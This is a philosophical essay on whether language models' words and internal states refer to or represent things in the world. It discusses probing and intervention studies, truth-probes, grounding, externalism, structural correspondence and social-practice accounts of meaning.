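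### Mistakes and beliefs

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a state represents a property in some task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Probes test whether the state carries the information, and interventions test whether the system uses it, but misrepresentation is harder to demonstrate.

After Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model's state seemed to be wrong about the passage. But the researchers produced that error themselves, and it counts as an error only if the state already meant something like "the passage is in Spanish". Mistakes that a network makes without interference would be better evidence. Suppose the Othello network outputs an illegal move, and the board that a probe decodes from its activations has one disc in the wrong place. The move would be legal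 if the disc were really there. If correcting that part of the activations leads the network to output a legal move, the inaccurate state explains the mistake, just as the value of r explains why Shea's robot stops short of its charger.

Someone could still describe the same state as accurate. Imagine a network for the matching task that always treats 6 and 9 as a match. If its variable stands for "these match", the network is wrong about 6 and 9, but if the variable stands for "these match, or they are 6 and 9", the network is never wrong. The second description fits the network better, just as "fly or pellet" fits the frog's cell better than "fly". This is the disjunction problem again, and more interventions won't solve it, because both descriptions are consistent with everything the network does.

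Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer the first description even though it fits less well. It is simpler, so it may predict more, and the wider system may treat the network's answer as an error and tend to correct it. Training can provide this kind of correction. If 6 and 9 came up during training, feedback marked "match" as wrong and adjusted the weights to make that answer less likely, even if not by enough to prevent it. If they never came up, training provided no such correction, and simplicity is the only reason left to prefer the first description.

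The most ambitious probes look for what a language model believes. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that doesn't require researchers to say which statements are true. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give each version a number between 0 and 1. If p and q are the two numbers, training reduces

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

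The first term is zero when p and q add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second is zero when the probe gives one of them a probability of 0. A model's beliefs should score well by this measure, but so would many other things, because the total is zero whenever one version of each question gets 1 and the other gets 0, no matter which. For ten questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to do this, and only one of them marks all the true answers as true. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that such probes can pick up irrelevant features, including meaningless words the researchers had added to the text.

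Supervised probes, which are trained on statements that researchers have labeled true or false, have a related problem. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did badly when the statements contained "not". A probe that responds to "Paris" and "France" occurring together would show this pattern, since "Paris is not in France" also mentions both. Besides probing, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered models' activations along a direction that separated true statements from false ones. This made the models treat some false statements as true and some true statements as false, so the direction influenced what the models did.

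Asking a model how it works is not a substitute for these experiments. Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier work at Anthropic in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had actually used.

A false belief would be the best example of misrepresentation, but it is also the case in which the possible contents are hardest to tell apart. Suppose a model has a state that normally goes with true statements, and that state is also present for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which many people wrongly believe. The model has made a mistake if the state means "this is true", but not if it means "people often say this". To decide between them, researchers could change the state and see how this affects tasks in which the two contents call for different behaviour, such as predicting survey answers and planning a visit to the Australian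 parliament. If the change altered the survey prediction but not the travel plan, "people often say this" would be the better description. If it switched the planned destination from Sydney to Canberra, there would be good reason to say that the state had misrepresented where the capital is.

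## Whether a language model's words and internal states refer to the world

When a chatbot answers "Canberra" to a question about the capital of Australia, the word might refer to the city, and so might the pattern of activations that led the model to produce it. Either could refer without the other. The word "Canberra" on a road sign refers to the city, although nothing inside the sign represents anything. Rats have no words, but their place cells may represent places. Arguments about whether language models "mean anything" often fail to separate the question of whether their words refer from the question of whether their internal states do.

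### Castaways, ants and a logic student

In an influential 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it breaks the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Bender and Koller think the octopus cannot know that "coconut" stands for coconuts, because it has had access only to the form of the messages. They think a language model is in the same position.

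They also predicted that the octopus would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The octopus argument therefore has to depend on the claim that form alone can't connect a word with a thing, however good the answers are.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that claim but deny that language models receive only form. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who sends a friend the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved the result. Luke knows of Peano only from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, so his only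 substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet his word "Peano" refers to Peano, since if it referred to Gödel, his message would be true.

According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They take this view, called externalism, from Kripke and Putnam. Putnam observed that many people can't tell elms from beeches, but someone who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" is still wrong, because in her community "beech" refers to beeches. A language model trained on Luke's article would receive a word with the same history and, like Luke, would have no access to that history.

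Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to the speech community whose words it uses. Membership may require intending to use words as others do, but this intention can't be very demanding, because children refer to things without having thought about speech communities.

They end with the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. The example shows that someone can refer to things without having seen or touched them. But Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out, so a critic who thinks reference requires intentions can accept that Izzy's words refer and still deny that the model's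 do.

### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely first on ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Her sentence is true on their interpretation, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what she said.

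Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and the conventions that give them meaning vary. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. They think a speaker's intentions, which need not be conscious, determine which conventions apply. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept explains what she says.

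The example of the bat shows that intentions can settle what a sentence means, but not that every meaningful sentence needs its own intention. An automatic board at a railway station may display "Paris 14:05" although nobody has thought about that train. The message still means that a train leaves for Paris at 14:05, and it is false if the train leaves an hour later. The engineers' general intention that the board should show departures seems to be enough to give the message this meaning.

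A company that builds a chatbot to answer questions in English has a similar general intention, which could give the chatbot's sentences derived meaning, like a fuel gauge's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the engineers decided in advance what each kind of message on the board would report, and that nobody did this for the chatbot. This difference may leave some of the chatbot's ambiguous sentences without a definite meaning, but it is harder to see why it would make "Paris is in France" meaningless.

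### Borrowed words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but think reference still requires intentions. Kripke himself said that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, her word no longer refers to the emperor. So they think that Luke refers to Peano partly because he intends to borrow the name, and that a language model can't have such an intention.

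Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take externalism further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that philosophers designed their theories of reference for human beings and should remove from those theories whatever applies only to humans. On their proposal, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of what a model associates with "Peano" comes from Peano, the name refers to him, even if much of the information is false and the model has no intentions.

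Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model has no information about Peano, only statistics about pieces of text, and that having a cause doesn't make something a representation. They add that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source for that name, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could avoid this result by looking for the source of the state active in a particular conversation, rather than a single source for the name. But they would then have to show that the model has separate states for different Muhammads, so the reference of its words would depend on what its internal states represent.

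Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers. A copy of a book is meaningful although the copier has no intentions, and they think a model's output can likewise get its meaning from the texts used in training, because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine training the model on texts from a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. The model would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to intelligibility. But people who speak English* can understand those texts, so the example changes what the texts mean without making them unintelligible. Externalists would expect the same weights to produce outputs with different meanings in the two cases, just as the same belief may be about different things in different surroundings.

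Another defence of a model's outputs is that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. To mean "and", perhaps one only has to infer "A and B" from "A" together with "B", and each of them from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this idea in 2022 to answer Bender and Koller. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic gate can have the same structure without meaning anything, and that the structure amounts to conjunction only if A and B are statements. That seems correct, but it doesn't independently support their conclusion, because a model's A and B fail to be statements only if their main argument works.

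Hattiangadi and Schoubye say chatbots are useful because readers give the outputs "ersatz" meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. The reader effectively pretends that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and chooses the meaning that fits the question. She can learn something true this way even if the answer has no meaning of its own.

### "It only predicts the next token"

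Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their claim that language models lack the necessary intentions on how the models work. Software first splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each token a number. They argue that this loses information about which units are meaningful. "Bat" starts out with the same list of numbers whether it means an animal or sports equipment. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, and the choice of each token it outputs is usually partly random.

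These facts establish less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye think. "Bat" enters the network as the same numbers every time, but later layers combine them with information from the surrounding words, so its state will differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Engineers can turn off the random choice. And Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" showed that a model's answer about how many legs an animal has can depend on one of the model's internal states. If that state stands for spiders, the answer "8" came from a state with the right content, much as Sita's words came from her concept of the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can deny that the state stands for spiders, but their case against the outputs then depends on a case against the internal states.

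*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), two of whose four authors work at Google, examines this way of arguing more generally. It covers attempts to show that language models have no mental states by describing how the models work ("it is just multiplying matrices") or how they came about ("it was trained to predict the next token"). Often the aim is to show that we don't need mental states to explain a model's behaviour. Such an argument succeeds only if the description competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs or understanding and is the better of the two.

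The explanations often don't compete, just as a description of someone's neurons doesn't normally rule out that she went to the kitchen because she wanted coffee. Predicting the next token also covers many tasks. A model could continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by drawing the conclusion, so its training objective doesn't rule out that it has learned to reason.

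Even when the explanations compete, the one that mentions only matrices may be worse, because it fits any output and so can't be used to predict what a model will do. By contrast, if a model can work out what people believe, we should expect it to succeed at other tasks that require this ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument from training is stronger for reports of conscious experience, because a model that learned from human descriptions of experiences would produce such reports whether or not it had experiences.

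Grzankowski and colleagues are also cautious about inferring from a model's mistakes that it lacks an ability. A model that can't count the r's in "strawberry" may receive the word as three tokens instead of ten letters. Models have also answered a well-known riddle with "the surgeon is the boy's mother" even when the story said that his mother had just died. People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

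They conclude that people may ascribe beliefs and desires to language models unless there is evidence against doing so, but should be more careful about consciousness. This is a reasonable response to bad arguments against machine minds, but it doesn't show which of a model's internal states are about something, or what they are about.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a model's internal states could be about the world without anyone interpreting them. They call this the vector grounding problem, after the lists of numbers, or vectors, that neural networks process. Stevan Harnad raised the same problem in 1990 for programs that manipulate symbols. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word with more Chinese words.

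Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or state to | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Things in the world | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory and motor representations | A mental image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words or concepts | "Pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding | Two people settling on the same meaning |
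| Epistemic | Stored information | Facts about dogs in a database |

They think only referential grounding solves the problem. A mental image of a dog is itself a representation, so connecting a word to it leaves open what makes the image about dogs. Other words, other speakers' concepts and databases are also representations, so connecting a word to them leaves the same question open.

In their view, a state is referentially grounded only if it has suitable causal links to the world and a history that gives it a function, so that it can be wrong. They argue that text supplies the causal links. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. A language model learns from what people wrote about uranium, which adds another link to the causal chain.

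The history is more difficult because predicting the next token is a task about text, and a model does it well by predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. If people rank answers partly by whether they are true, Coelho Mollo and Millière think the model acquires the function of producing true statements, which would make a false answer an error about the world and not just an unlikely piece of text.

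However, feedback rewards answers that people *judge* to be true. If the raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney". One could therefore say that the model's function is to produce what raters accept, which is a version of the frog's problem with flies and pellets. Shea's approach suggests a solution when the raters check the facts, because the truth of an answer then helps explain its high rank. If they only go by what sounds plausible, their feedback connects the model much less closely to the facts.

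Coelho Mollo and Millière think that examples in a prompt can also supply a function temporarily. Researchers have given a model colour words with their computer colour codes, then asked it for the codes of other colours. Each question has a right answer, which the model can get wrong. But matching a word to a code connects one notation with another, so this is weaker evidence of a link to the world than feedback from someone who has checked a fact.

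*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately make no claim about understanding. A state that is about Paris and can be wrong about it would be a representation even if the model understood nothing.

### A match that the model uses

Researchers have found that relations between some of a model's internal states resemble relations in the world. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, but the match was modest.

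Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such a match isn't enough for representation. Matches in structure are easy to find, so one may be a coincidence. A match with the colours may also be a side effect of learning how people use words. If people use "red" and "orange" in similar contexts, a model that has learned only this usage will have states that match the colours too.

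Williams therefore applies Shea's two conditions: the model's processing must be sensitive to the relations between the states, and the match must help to explain the model's success. If neurons differed in colour and their shades happened to match something in the world, the shades would represent nothing unless some process in the brain responded to them. Patterns in a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

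There is some evidence that models can meet the sensitivity condition. In 2024 Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer a question about the capital of Poland after seeing France paired with Paris. In certain layers, the network added a vector to its activations that changed its output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that the model may be using the relation between its states for a country and its capital, but regards this as speculative.

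Whether the match explains success depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people write but gets the question wrong. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks a model's training determines which standard applies. The answer is a success for a model trained only to predict text and a failure for one trained through feedback to be accurate.

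But Williams adds that a model trained only to predict text could still represent the world as a means of doing so. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. The Othello network, for example, used information about the board to predict moves. Human feedback may therefore be only one of the ways a model's states can come to represent the world.

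Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model uses the real relations between countries and capitals or the relations between the words for them. These can differ, since "Sydney" may appear with "Australia" in texts more often than "Canberra" does. Researchers could adjust the model's activations to match one set of relations or the other and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they moved a model's activations for a city away from those that fitted its true location, the model got worse at naming the country. Moving them closer helped only slightly. They didn't compare this with changes that affected only the match with word statistics, so their result doesn't settle whether the model used the cities' real locations or the word statistics.

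### A state for "Paris"

Suppose a chatbot has an activation pattern that appears whenever a text concerns Paris, even if the text mentions only the Eiffel Tower, and that changing the pattern changes the chatbot's answers about the city. The main theories of content give different reasons for saying that the pattern is or is not about Paris.

On an informational theory, the pattern most obviously carries information about the text. It makes it very likely that the model's input concerns Paris, but not that the city is nearby. Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so words are only loosely linked to what they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière would trace the pattern back through the training texts to people who had dealt with the city. That history connects the pattern with Paris, but also with the word "Paris", with writers and with keyboards,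 so information alone doesn't determine that the pattern represents the city rather than one of these other things.

On a theory based on selection, what the pattern represents depends on why training kept it. If training rewarded only the prediction of text, the pattern may have survived because it helped the model predict what writers would say next, which favours the content "this text concerns Paris". If people then checked the model's answers and rewarded accurate ones, the pattern also survived because it helped produce true statements about the city. As with the frog, Neander and Millikan could disagree. Neander would look at what the pattern responds to, which is text, while Millikan would look at what had to be true for the model to use the pattern successfully, which may be a fact about Paris.

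On a structural theory, the model's pattern for Paris gets its content from its relations to other patterns. It is related to the pattern for France as the Warsaw pattern is to the pattern for Poland, and its distances from the patterns for other cities may match the distances on a map. If swapping the Paris and Warsaw patterns made the model give wrong directions and name the wrong countries, this match between patterns and places would help explain why the model usually gets them right. If a match with how people use city names explained that equally well, the theory wouldn't settle whether the pattern stands for the city or for the role of its name in the language.

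An interpretive theory, such as Dennett's or Davidson's, starts from the chatbot's behaviour as a whole. Suppose it answers questions about Paris, plans a visit and corrects someone who confuses the city with Paris in Texas. We make best sense of this behaviour by interpreting the chatbot as having information about the French capital. On this theory, it can have that information even if no single internal pattern stands for Paris.

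Cappelen and Dever rely partly on behaviour of this kind. They say that the impression of talking to a language user soon disappears with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple 1960s chatbot, but not with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, object that models' accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more consistent model might simply produce a stronger illusion. For an interpretive theorist, however, having content consists in behaving in ways that continue to support the interpretation under every test, so anyone who thinks that such behaviour could still be an illusion has rejected the theory.

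Experiments could resolve some of these disagreements. If the pattern explained the chatbot's success only because it matched how people use words, a structural theorist should conclude that it represents language. If it explained successful plans and accurate answers even where common usage is misleading, both selection-based and structural theories would support the conclusion that it represents the city.

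### Meaning as a social practice

Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein object that the search for a state that stands for Paris starts from a mistaken idea of meaning. They hold that words have meaning because people use them in shared activities with standards of correct use, not because an inner state accompanies them. Fenoglio (2026) applies this view to chatbots in *Asymmetric Communication*. When a person says that a train leaves at noon, others can challenge her, ask for her reasons and hold her responsible if she is wrong. With a chatbot, Fenoglio argues, only the humans take part in these practices. They decide whether an answer is correct and are accountable for relying on it, and the answer counts as information or advice only because they treat it that way.

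Fenoglio doesn't think a more capable model would change this, because having a position in such a practice isn't an ability that a test could detect. A model may track its own internal states and report them accurately without committing itself to anything. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

This is a plausible account of what it takes to make a promise or an assertion, but a less convincing objection to inner representation. Nobody can hold a rat responsible for what its place cells do, but the cells may still misrepresent where it is. Fenoglio could answer, as Hutto and Myin do about the frog, that a mere correlation can't be true or false.

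Fenoglio's view also conflicts with Mandelkern and Linzen's, although neither view makes meaning depend on inner representations. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's word can refer because of the word's history in a community. For Fenoglio, the model's words have meaning only through the people who take them up. But a chatbot might send "one ticket to Paris, Friday" to a booking program that issues the ticket before anyone reads the message. The order seems to be for Paris even though no one has read it. Fenoglio could say that people built the system and are responsible for what it does. That settles who is accountable for the ticket, but Fenoglio would still have to explain why the order was for Paris and not Rome.

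### Tools, cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the grounding problem, though many people expect one to solve it. They imagine engineers fitting millions of people at birth with a brain implant that records everything they perceive and do, then training a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would learn how the sight of a football goes with the feeling of a kick, so its states would have plenty of sensorimotor grounding. But it would have processed only recordings of other people's contact with the world. These recordings would differ from text in degree, by carrying far more information about footballs.

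A model trained on pictures and captions is in a similar position, because it learns which images go with which words. But if the chatbot had a live camera, and its pattern for Paris also appeared when the camera faced the Eiffel Tower, the city could cause the pattern without anyone first writing about it. Proponents of the informational theory would then have a better reason to say that the pattern is about the city, though they would still have to explain why it isn't also about postcards and replicas.

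Giving a model tools or a body does more to change what counts as success. Williams mentions SayCan, a language model connected to a robot. In response to "I spilled my drink, can you help?", it breaks the request into steps such as finding a sponge and taking it to the spill. The plan works only if there is a sponge where the robot looks. A chatbot that books trains is an intermediate case, because it acts only through text but a mistake can leave a passenger in the wrong city. On Shea's account, such outcomes help to give a model's states content if they shaped its training, or if engineers designed it to achieve them. Connecting a finished model to a camera or a booking program doesn't give it a history of learning from the results.

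Giving a machine a body wouldn't satisfy Fenoglio, who thinks no design can give a machine a position in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, but it might weaken Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. Suppose a robot has one internal state that responds to flying mammals and another that responds to sports equipment, and training on real objects has corrected its use of both. It looks at a cricket bat in a window, enters the state for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." If Sita's sentence was false because her concept of the animal explained why she said it, there is a similar reason to call the robot's sentence false.
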